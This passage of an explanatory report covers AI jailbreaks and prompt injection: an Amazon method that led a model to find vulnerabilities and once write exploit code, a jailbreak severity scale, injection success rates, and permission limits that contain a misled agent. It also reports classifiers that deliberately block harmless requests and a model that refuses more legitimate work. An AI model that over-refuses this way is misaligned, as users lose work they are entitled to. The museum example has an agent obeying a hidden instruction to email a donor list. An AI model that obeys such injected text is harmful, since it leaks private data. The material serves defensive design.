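Separately, the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access for all foreign nationals. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* says that, to comply, the company had to disable Fable 5 and the related Mythos 5 for every customer. Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 Are Back with New Security Guardrails* traces the order to a report from Amazon, whose researchers had found a way to make Fable 5 identify software vulnerabilities and, in one case, provide code to exploit one. Anthropic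 replied that the method revealed no abilities unique to its strongest models, and brought Fable 5 back with an improved classifier.

Anthropic then explained that it deliberately blocks some harmless requests that resemble dangerous ones. This "safety margin" is larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models. The classifiers are meant to allow tasks such as debugging and analysing logs, but may block some of them by mistake. Anthropic also relies on safety training, access controls and monitoring after the fact.

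Anthropic proposed rating the severity of cybersecurity jailbreaks from 0 to 4. The score depends on how much a method adds to an attacker's existing tools, how many tasks it works on, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. Anthropic illustrates the first factor with Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that led a model to discover the flaw before anyone knew of it would have been serious, but one that found it now would score 0 because every scanner already detects it. An attack success rate would miss this difference because it counts each as one success.

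System cards, the reports that developers publish with new models, suggest progress against prompt injection. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 had the best result so far on a prompt-injection test by the security company Gray Swan. According to Digital Applied (2026), an agency that summarised the system card for Fable 5, adaptive injection attacks in coding tasks succeeded 0.41% of the time against Fable 5 and 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8.

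The 0.41% rate could be per attempt or per scenario, and the test allowed 200 attempts per scenario. If it is per attempt, an attacker with 200 independent attempts would have about a 56% chance of succeeding at least once. If it is the share of scenarios in which any attempt succeeded, the protection is much stronger.

Anthropic found that Claude Sonnet 5 resisted prompt injection better than Sonnet 4.6 and refused malicious coding requests more reliably, but also refused more legitimate ones. Anthropic reports that Mythos 5.1, from September 2026, gave undesirable answers to single harmful messages somewhat more often than other recent Claude models. Mythos 5.1 behaved better with the safety instructions in the system prompt of Anthropic's own chatbot, so a developer who uses the API without them may get less protection than a chatbot user.

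### Limits on what a misled agent can do

If an agent can send emails or delete files, an operator can limit its permissions in ordinary software outside the model, which reduces the damage from an attack even if nobody detects it. These limits apply no matter how an attacker disguises an instruction, because the agent can't use a tool it doesn't have.

Suppose a museum uses an agent to sort letters from visitors and draft replies. One letter contains a hidden instruction to email the museum's donor list to a stranger. If the agent can read the donor list and send email, the museum depends on the model and its filters to stop the attack. Limiting the agent to reading the current letter and saving a draft makes the attack fail even if the model follows the instruction.

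Even a narrow permission to send messages can let an attacker extract data. The museum might let the agent reply only to the person who wrote the letter, but that person may be the attacker. If the agent can also read the donor list, its reply could leak it. The attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot relied on a similar combination of untrusted text, private data and a way to send information out, and removing any one of these would have stopped it.

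An operator can also change permissions during a task. The museum's agent might have access to the donor list while it follows a request from staff, but lose that access as soon as it opens a letter from outside. The software needs to enforce this rule, because a model that has read a malicious letter may not follow the rule.

Restricting an agent's permissions can make it less useful. An agent that can't send email leaves more work for staff, and a programming agent needs to change files to be useful at all. An attacker may also misuse an action the agent is allowed to take, for example by having it save a false draft that a busy employee then sends. Restricting permissions does little against an ordinary jailbreak, where the harm is in the text of the answer.

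The software can ask a person to approve actions that an agent needs but could misuse. The request should show the actual recipient, file or payment, since a misled model could describe the action inaccurately. Approval works best for rare actions that are hard to undo, because people who have to approve every step soon stop reading the requests.
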